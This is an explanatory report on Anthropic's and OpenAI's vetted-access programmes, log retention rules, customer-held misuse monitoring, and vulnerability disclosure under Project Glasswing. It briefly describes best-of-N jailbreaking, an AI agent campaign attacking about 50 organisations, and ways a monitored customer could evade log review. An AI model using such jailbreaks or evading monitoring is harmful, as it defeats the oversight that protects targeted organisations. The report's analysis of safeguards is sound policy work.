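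Anthropic can check some of the login settings. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the programme's requirements, and the two higher tiers must turn off API keys. Anthropic cannot check a tester's laptop in the same way, so it relies more on the firm's assurances about how files are controlled. Individuals with Defense Access must prove their identity with an official photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie, but the requirements for devices, networks and background checks apply only from Red Team Access upward.

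The programme may have further rules that are not public. In October, Anthropic referred customers to a separate help article on the programme's security requirements. It also told applicants for managed services to confirm six security commitments, which it did not list, and to accept a contract called the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Neither the article nor the addendum appears to be public. Either could include duties to encrypt or delete exploits, but a hospital choosing a testing firm cannot easily find out what the firm has promised.

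Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, its general contract with business partners, is public and allows for addenda for particular schemes. The Cyber Defender addendum may be one of these, though the main evidence is its name. The general contract requires partners to destroy Anthropic's confidential information on request, except for copies in automatic backups, which must stay confidential. Partners must report a confirmed security incident affecting that information within 72 hours, and Anthropic may inspect their records for up to a year after the contract ends. An exploit that Dana wrote for a client would not normally count as Anthropic's confidential information, but Anthropic could adapt these duties to cover exploits without much redrafting. The exception for backups would then cover the copies that a laptop makes automatically, which are one of the harder practical problems.

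Anthropic also manages onward sharing by choosing its customers. Its October guidance warned that capabilities were more likely to be "passed on or repurposed" if an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to give up its access. These checks may keep out a firm that would hand exploits to an intelligence agency, but they would miss an approved firm that later takes on such a client, unless Anthropic reviews the firm's access again.

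### Terms for biologists

The Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a vetted tester who asks about virology still faces the usual restrictions. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. It gives them Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research and development, but keeps the safeguards in other fields. The first participants had enrolled by late August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

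Anthropic's announcements of the biology scheme contain no rule on storing, sharing or deleting outputs, and no equivalent of the ban on giving clients raw output. Its separate AI for Science scheme, which gives research projects up to $50,000 each in credits, does not relax the safeguards. Anthropic offers its participants neither non-public models nor an exemption from the *Usage Policy*.

The cybersecurity rule would be hard to transfer to biology. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on protein design, it sent the model's designs to two outside organisations, which tested in the laboratory whether the proteins bound to their targets. Nearly half did, across 12 targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. The organisations needed the exact designs because a protein can't be made from a summary of its sequence, whereas a hospital can repair its website from a description of the flaw.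 Designs like these are mostly useful for medicines. With a hazardous protocol, though, an edit that made the text safe to send might also make it useless to a legitimate collaborator. A rule for biology would probably have to specify who may receive a file and under what conditions, since requiring a review would achieve less.

If a protocol leaked, Anthropic's watermark might show that Claude had helped to write it. To comply with European rules, the company adds an invisible statistical pattern to text from models released after 2 August 2026, and bodies such as regulators and police forces can apply to use the detection tool. But the watermark contains no information about the user or organisation, so investigators would need a record of what each customer had generated to find out which vetted laboratory the protocol came from.

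## The 30-day retention rule for Anthropic's most capable models and the move to customer storage

Anthropic could use its logs to identify which laboratory had generated a leaked protocol, but until June 2026 some of its business customers had zero data retention, so the company kept no log of their work. Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models. Customers objected, and by November the company had built a system that lets them store the log themselves. These rules cover only the log, not the files that users save from the model's answers.

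### The rule of 9 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers its "covered models", meaning the Mythos class and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on standard terms, because the company already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to turn storage on before they could use the new models. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the requirement overrode agreements customers had already negotiated, and that customers could not opt out.

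Zero data retention had never covered files that customers upload for reuse. Anthropic keeps these until the customer deletes them, even if it has agreed not to retain prompts. A tester who uploaded an exploit for the model to improve might therefore have left a copy with Anthropic without realising.

Anthropic introduced the rule because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the repetition. Larger operations also produce patterns across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one that Anthropic documented in September, in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegated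 tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes a simpler example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a separate conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A vetted tester might ask both questions in an ordinary week. When users are vetted, a suspicious pattern is only a reason to check the context, and reviewers need the conversations to do that.

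This reasoning supports keeping records for a while, but it doesn't explain the choice of 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic never claimed detection required 30 days specifically. If an attacker waited five weeks between steps, the record of one step could be deleted before the next.

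By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and obtain records of who has accessed their data. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's agent platform, the stored conversations stay in Amazon's or Google's cloud rather than on Anthropic's systems.

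Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the period as "at least 30 days", with an exception for safety investigations. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the company's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. If the monitoring flags exploits that vetted users are allowed to write, Anthropic could keep the most dangerous part of the log the longest.

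### Why regulated firms objected

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why many customers could not agree to have conversations stored, even though they accepted that it had security value. If another supplier held their sensitive data, they would have to notify their own clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some also worked under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports, which their own staff were cleared to read but Anthropic's reviewers were not.

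*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI systems, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A security firm with an unpublished vulnerability has a similar worry, since both kinds of material lose their value once outsiders have seen them.

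Anthropic had expected complaints. In an August risk report, it called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, but said it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. It had also decided not to apply the rule to the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

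On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was developing a system for storing the records with customers, so work on it had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications. The offer excluded Mythos, and Anthropic reserved the right to change or withdraw it. Real-time classifiers still checked every request, but some customers were using Fable without the log that Anthropic had called essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic may have found this acceptable for a short time because Fable blocks more dangerous requests than Mythos does.

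### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened the system to eligible organisations as a public beta on 23 November 2026. At launch it worked with Anthropic's own platform, that platform's Amazon Web Services version, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's Foundry to follow. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the investment firm Bridgewater and the software companies Salesforce and Stripe had tried it in private testing. Customers outside the beta and the temporary arrangement remain under the June rule, and Anthropic either holds their logs or leaves them with the cloud provider.

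If a customer turns on all the options, an exchange with the model goes through five steps:

1. The system writes an encrypted record of the exchange to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Google. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies once the transfer is complete. The customer must keep the record for 30 days.
2. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the audit log.
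3. Automated software scans the stored records for patterns that suggest misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs this software.
4. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses.
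5. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the scans are occasional and last 15 minutes (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). He also said that Anthropic receives its own alert, without access to the related data. In September, the company had mentioned only flags sent directly to the customer. Anthropic's alert makes it harder for a customer to quietly ignore a flag, because Anthropic knows the flag exists and can ask what happened.

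The fifth step may be difficult in practice. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Reviewers may have to use the transcript number to find the same exchange in their own application's records. If the firm kept no such records, it would know that something was wrong but could not see what it was.

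The records can include the model's reasoning and its answers, so a log of exploit development might contain ideas that never reached the finished code. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers requests sent through the main programming interface but not uploaded files, batch job results or managed agent sessions. Anthropic could therefore still hold data from a managed agent used to develop an exploit.

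### OpenAI's approach to retention

OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default when customers' software uses its models. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Unlike Anthropic in June, OpenAI kept letting approved customers exclude their prompts and responses from these logs when they used its most capable models.

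OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which some cybersecurity customers must now use to access GPT‑6 Cyber. The design resembles Anthropic's. Automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with keys the customer controls. The customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. Customers who appeal can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

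OpenAI can still take back custody by making a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, after notifying that customer in writing. Under Private Retention, it stores the content in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, it may keep flagged content and have people read it if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer that had misused the model would therefore receive a warning before OpenAI started collecting evidence, and OpenAI could not recover earlier exchanges it had never stored.

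OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, but only a small group of companies could use it in late November, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By then OpenAI was also testing Private Inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its models processed them.

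In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia also thought zero data retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

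### When a court overrides deletion

A developer that promises to delete its copy may be legally barred from doing so. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* presents the order as a warning that a court can demand any data a company stores.

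Although the suit was about copyright, an order of this kind also covers dangerous material. If a user had generated an exploit and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep and protect a copy that neither of them wanted. Anthropic's June rule makes an exception for data the company is legally required to keep, so the same situation could arise there.

Customer storage makes the legal position less certain. Neither company has addressed whether a court hearing a case against the developer could issue orders covering logs held by its customers. A court could also order a customer that is being sued to keep its logs beyond the 30 days, even if the case had nothing to do with Anthropic.

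### Should the monitored organisation hold the evidence?

Customer storage gives an organisation control of the evidence of its own misuse. Suppose Dana, the tester in the hypothetical hospital case, works for a firm of six people, and the owner has been using the firm's account to break into a competitor's network. The scan flags his conversations and sends the alert to the firm, where he reads it. He tells Anthropic that the activity was an authorised test. Anthropic knows the category of suspected harm but cannot open the transcripts to check his claim, and authorised tests look like attacks. It could suspend the firm on suspicion alone, but that would risk cutting off honest testers for doing their jobs.

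A large bank, by contrast, has a security department separate from the engineers it monitors, and regulators examine the bank as a whole. If an outsider steals its credentials or an employee misuses their access, the bank is a victim and has good reason to investigate. It might still prefer to handle an embarrassing case quietly, but it would have to mislead Anthropic and perhaps its regulator to do so.

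The main reply to the objection is that outside custody kept some of these firms from using the models at all. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design the system, told Anthropic that it could now "keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". Help Net Security cautions against reading such statements as a survey of the market, since they come from large companies that chose to take part. But Microsoft's restrictions suggest the problem was real. A firm that turned down Anthropic's terms could also have gone to a competitor that offered zero data retention, and then there might have been no stored conversations to examine.

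Customer storage gives Anthropic less evidence than the June rule did, because its reviewers can no longer read a flagged conversation. It is still an improvement on the zero data retention that regulated firms had before June, when nobody could read a flagged conversation after the event because the provider had not stored it. It is probably also the most that many of those firms would accept.

Customer storage works less well against attacks that involve several organisations. Anthropic argued for retention because misuse can spread across accounts. If a thief steals credentials from three companies and uses each for one part of an attack, each company's storage contains only that part. Anthropic receives the alerts from all three and might notice a connection, but only if each part looks suspicious enough to trigger an alert by itself.

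Outsiders also have to rely on both companies' own descriptions of how the scanning works. The companies' software must decrypt conversations to analyse them, so a company's systems can read the content even if it promises that its employees cannot. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, before Anthropic's system launched.

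Anthropic could reduce the risk from dishonest customers without taking the logs back. Cloud storage services can lock files so that even their owner cannot delete them before a set date, and a 30-day lock would stop the firm's owner from destroying the logs after an alert. For small firms with exemptions, Anthropic could also require an outside reviewer with the right clearances so that no one reviews their own conduct, though this would cost more.

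### A 30-day log and a 90-day deadline

Security researchers often give a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, three times Anthropic's minimum retention period. Suppose Dana's firm uses a covered model under the June rule. On day 0, she finds a new flaw in the hospital's appointments software, has the model write an exploit and sends it privately to the maintainer. On day 30, Anthropic's system deletes the log of the exchange. On day 60, while the maintainer is still working on a patch, someone breaks into a second hospital through the same flaw. The police ask whether the attacker's code came from Dana.

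| Party | What it still has on day 60 | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if nothing flagged the exchange | Probably account records | That Dana's firm had access | What the model wrote for her |
| Anthropic, if its systems flagged the exchange | The prompts and the code | What the model wrote, and when | What happened to the file afterwards |
| Dana's firm | The exploit and her notes | What her file contains now | That nobody has altered or copied it |
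| The maintainer | Her report, with its date of arrival | What she sent, and when | Whether she had other versions |
| The second hospital | Traces of the attack, perhaps including the code | How the attacker got in | Where the code came from |

Dana's best witness is the maintainer, who has no stake in her reputation and has held a dated copy of her code since day 0. If the attacker's code differs from that copy, she has some evidence that it came from elsewhere, though the attacker could have rewritten hers. If the two match closely, that counts against her, even though the model might have given another customer almost the same code.

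On day 20, Anthropic could have checked that possibility by searching its logs for anyone else who had asked about the appointments software. By day 60, it has only the exchanges since day 30 and any earlier ones its systems flagged. It could still find an attacker who generated an exploit on day 50, but it might have no record of one who generated an exploit on day 10 and waited to use it.

With customer storage, whether the record still exists on day 60 depends on what Dana's firm chose to do. The firm had to keep it for 30 days and, since it controls the storage, could presumably keep it longer. It might then still have an encrypted record that supports her account. But if the record contradicted her, the firm could delete it once news of the attack broke, unless a court order or a storage lock prevented that. Under the temporary zero data retention, the exchange would not have been stored.

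Keeping every log for 90 days would cover the whole disclosure period, but Anthropic would also be storing exploits before the flaws were fixed, when a thief would most want them. A safer improvement would be to delete the code on day 30 and keep only its cryptographic fingerprint until the deadline. Dana could then show that she had not altered her file, and a thief who stole the fingerprint could not use it to break into anything.

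The deletion on day 30 does not affect Dana's laptop, where the exploit is still stored on day 60 and still works against every hospital that runs the software. Neither the June rule nor Enterprise Frontier Safeguards requires her to encrypt the exploit, tell anyone if it is stolen, or delete it when the patch comes out.

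## Project Glasswing and the disclosure of vulnerabilities found with AI

Anthropic's retention rules don't specify whom Dana may tell about the flaw she has found. A contract with Anthropic did restrict this for the first members of Project Glasswing, who at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 so that organisations responsible for critical software could search it for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not think safe to release to the public. Anthropic relaxed the contract terms in May, amid complaints that smaller organisations running the same software were not receiving warnings.

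### What the April agreements kept secret

Anthropic launched the project with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations, according to its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners were to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The announcement did not explain what partners could tell anyone else.

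The agreements do not appear to be public, and accounts of them differ. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported for Reuters that a spokesperson said there was never "a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Anthropic had written confidentiality into partners' contracts at their request. The partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they worried that attackers would target them.

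Both concerns make sense for a partner's own systems, since a list of a bank's unpatched flaws would help attackers break in. They are weaker reasons for secrecy about a component that thousands of other organisations run, because those organisations might want to protect themselves too.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a party commission on AI, made this objection in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, which his office published in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He understood that Anthropic had made partners sign an agreement that stopped them telling any other organisation about critical flaws, and he asked the company to nullify that restriction. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software, though he accepted the need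 for some vetting. He also asked OpenAI to let its vetted users share such warnings, which OpenAI's terms of August 2026 appear to allow.

American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* noted that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, so smaller banks depended on it for news of flaws in software they also used. But Quartz reported that banks with access were passing findings to community and regional banks. Either the contracts' limits on sharing had exceptions or some partners interpreted them loosely.

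Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. But American Banker reported that Anthropic had told partners about the change in the days before he released the letter. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology told Security Boulevard that competition from OpenAI's Daybreak was a more believable cause (*Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings*).

### What the May revision allows

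Partners may now disclose that they belong to Glasswing and, at their own discretion, share findings, best practices, tools or code from the programme. According to Babu, they may share these with regulators, other government bodies, trade associations, open-source maintainers, other companies' security staff, journalists and the general public. Partners must follow responsible-disclosure norms when sharing.

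The permission covers tools and code as well as findings, as Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* also reports. Exploits are code, and neither account mentions an exception for them, so any limit on sharing them has to come from the norms, which Anthropic's published statement did not define. The Next Web took the norms to include reasonable time for patching and restraint about details that attackers could use. On that reading, a partner could send an exploit to the maintainer immediately but could not post it online before the flaw was patched.

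A private transfer to another defender is harder to classify. A large bank might email a working exploit to a regional bank before a patch exists, so the regional bank can test whether its firewall stops the attack. Zhang called the partners' discretion a grey area, because no law or industry convention governs how they use it. She also asked how outsiders could know which organisations had the same vulnerability.

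Anthropic is stricter with the testing firms in its Cyber Verification Program and bars them from giving clients raw output. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into that programme's Specialized Access tier. Anthropic did not state in its notice whether the sharing terms agreed in May still applied.

In a letter of 13 May, 35 House members from both parties asked the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, for a framework to decide which findings to publish, which to share only with affected vendors or vetted defenders, and which to keep within government (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The framework would cover exploits, proof-of-concept code, and hazardous biological findings. Gottheimer signed this letter too. The two requests are compatible, because a large hospital can warn a small one without sending it the exploit.

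### From private report to publication

Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure. Anthropic set out its own version in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). The policy applies to flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software that it has permission to test. It does not bind Glasswing partners, but it is a good guide to what Anthropic considers normal. An ordinary case goes through six steps:

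1. A human security researcher reviews the model's finding and confirms it.
2. Anthropic reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, labels it as AI-discovered and, where it can, suggests a patch.
3. An embargo begins. Anthropic keeps the details private for up to 90 days while the maintainer works on a fix, and may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If nobody replies within 30 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator.
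4. The maintainer releases a patch.
5. Anthropic generally waits 45 days so that users can install it.
6. Anthropic publishes the full technical details.

If Anthropic reported a flaw on 1 March and the maintainer patched it on 15 March, full publication would follow on about 29 April. If no patch appeared, Anthropic could publish on 30 May, or on 13 June after an extension. It can depart from these dates, for example when a patch is unusually hard to install. For a critical flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

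Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has rules similar to Anthropic's. Its *90+30 policy* also sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. For other flaws, vendors get 90 days to produce a patch, and users get 30 days to install it, compared with 45 under Anthropic's policy.

Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found Anthropic's policy contradictory. In one passage, Anthropic promises to share details with defenders after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but in another it imposes a 45-day wait. Anthropic may mean that it will notify defenders briefly when the patch appears and release the full analysis later.

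It is also unclear when the 90 days begin. Anthropic's progress update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the convention as 90 days from discovery, while Project Zero counts from the report to the vendor. The difference matters when a finder has a backlog. If the 90 days start at discovery, they could run out before the maintainer has heard of the flaw, but starting them at the report lets the finder hold the flaw for months without missing a deadline.

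### The flaw, the proof of concept and the working exploit

A partner that wants to warn others about a flaw can tell them only that it exists, or can also share a proof of concept or a working exploit. A proof of concept is code that only has to show the flaw is real, while a working exploit is code that does what an attacker wants.

| Material | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
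| The fact of a flaw | Preparing for an update, or isolating the product | A hint about where to look |
| A proof of concept | Confirming the flaw and testing the patch | Code to develop further |
| A working exploit | Testing whether other defences stop a full attack | A ready attack on unpatched systems |

In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero publishes the vendor's name, the affected product and the 90-day deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It withholds technical details and proof-of-concept code until the deadline expires, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. The early notice is meant to shorten the delay when one company's fix has to pass through other companies' products before it reaches users. Google is trying the same policy for Big Sleep, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

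Naming a product gives away little if it is an operating system with millions of lines of code, but much more if it is a small library that an AI model could search in an afternoon.

AI also makes it easier to get from one row of the table to the next. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into building blocks and then combine these into a complete attack. In Anthropic's own tests, the model produced a working exploit at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. Someone with a comparable model might therefore need only a good description of a flaw to exploit it.

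A proof of concept can also be close to a working attack. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes one that Anthropic built with an internal model. When a Chrome user on a Mac loaded a web page, the code escaped the browser's protections and opened the Calculator app. Opening Calculator is harmless, but an attacker who had the code would only need to replace that last step.

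Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for publishing exploit code. It refers to "full technical details", which may or may not include a working exploit. For findings on its public dashboard, Anthropic publishes the steps to reproduce the flaw after the embargo ends, but the record contains only a fingerprint of the proof of concept. This keeps ready-made code away from unskilled attackers, but a skilled attacker could probably rebuild it from the steps.

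### Anthropic's own stock of findings

Anthropic's staff use Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, so the company is a custodian of flaws and exploits as well as the supplier of the model. Anthropic (2026) reports the following totals on the dashboard as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
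| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the firms' check | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported by that route. Some of these were already known or not worth fixing. But Anthropic concedes that it has not yet reported "many" confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity, so it knows how to attack software whose maintainers have not been warned.

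Thieves have taken collections of exploits before, but neither the disclosure policy nor the dashboard explains how Anthropic stores its exploits, which employees can open them or when it deletes them. The six outside firms, which reproduce each flaw they review, also hold at least some of the material. The policy sets deadlines for publishing flaws, but doesn't cover how Anthropic should protect its files before then or what it should do with them afterwards.

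Anthropic sometimes withholds details of a vulnerability even after it has been patched. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices. The exploit would let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers had fixed the flaw by 22 May, but Anthropic planned to wait some weeks longer before releasing its full analysis.

Partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning up to October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figure came from only 33 organisations and that companies had released just over 9,300 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, so the number of flaws still unpatched is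 uncertain. The partners' figures are survey answers that no outsider has checked, and Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher.

### How a hash proves an undisclosed finding

Anthropic has published cryptographic hashes as evidence of flaws it cannot yet describe. A hash is a fingerprint of a document, like the one Dana's firm could have kept of a deleted exploit. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a document from its hash or write a second document with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash first, reveal the document later and show that it has not rewritten it.

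The first hashes accompanied the April launch, in Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic has since set up a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in early November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how an entry works:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format, with the project's name, the location of the flaw, its severity, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it.
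2. It computes a hash of the proof-of-concept code and puts that hash, but not the code, into the document.
3. It computes a second hash, of the whole document, and publishes it in the ledger.
4. Once it has told the maintainer, it adds the severity and the status of the report.
5. When the embargo ends, it publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The second step lets readers check the document without receiving the exploit. If Anthropic later gave the code to an investigator, the investigator could also confirm that it matched the original record.

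Before a document is public, outsiders cannot tell from its hash whether it describes a serious flaw or a mistake. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only a hash and a date. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so an outsider can be sure only that the document existed when the hash appeared online. The hash also cannot show whether someone has stolen the document.

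The ledger is also incomplete because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. This leaves out roughly four in five candidates, though many of those may be false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic did not update the ledger between 22 May and about the start of September. Anyone who wanted to check whether Anthropic was meeting its deadlines had to wait until then.

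### More reports than maintainers can handle

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that Anthropic scans. In May, Anthropic reported that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported. Anthropic said a patch took two weeks on average, but that figure presumably excludes the flaws that were still open, and including them would have raised the average.

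Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the programme's most persistent critic. In June, he calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidate vulnerabilities at its pace so far. In November, he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and called this "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) cited the same number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

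Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date. The ledger probably misses recent patches, because a finding's details are added only when its embargo ends. Garrity also compared his count of 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer had seen. Comparing the 629 patches with the 5,087 reports is fairer to Anthropic, but the resulting rate of about 12% is still poor.

Anthropic has sped up its reporting by checking less. Its March 2026 policy described human review as the general rule, but by November it had sent nearly two-thirds of its reports without having the independent firms check them. In October, it launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects that leaves maintainers to do more of the checking. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had received, confirmed six as low-severity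 flaws and had nine left to assess. VulnCheck argued that these results cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but that rate covers only findings the firms reviewed. Curl's experience suggests that the firms' review had been saving maintainers a lot of work.

Neither Anthropic nor Project Zero has announced a longer standard deadline in response to the large number of reports. Project Zero kept its 90-day and 30-day periods when it introduced early notices. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with any project before sending it a large batch of reports. It has also offered money, including a $35 million fund for open-source security announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Pacing helps maintainers, but it keeps unreported flaws in Anthropic's files and in the software people use for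 longer.

Slow patching is more dangerous if attackers are quick. Once a patch is out, they can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. The research firm Gartner warned that the time between patch and exploit has "collapsed", according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, but the article included no measurements. VulnCheck had found attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credited to Anthropic. Attackers may have had little use for the rest, though some attacks go unnoticed and the count excludes flaws that are still secret. If Gartner is right, Anthropic's 45-day wait mainly holds back attackers who cannot work out the flaw from the patch.

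### When the law requires a report

Embargoes are mostly voluntary, but some governments require companies to report flaws to them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and hardware products to report a vulnerability once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for this duty. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

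The EU's 72-hour notification requires general information about the product, the vulnerability and the exploit, but does not require a copy of the exploit. A proof of concept that Dana writes for an authorised test does not trigger the duty to notify, because no malicious actor has used it. The manufacturer's duties mostly do not apply to volunteers who give their software away outside any commercial activity, so the law does little to speed up the projects with the longest backlogs.

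China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, go further. A company that provides network products in China must report a vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a patch is available, and they may not distribute tools made for malicious exploitation. They also may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider.

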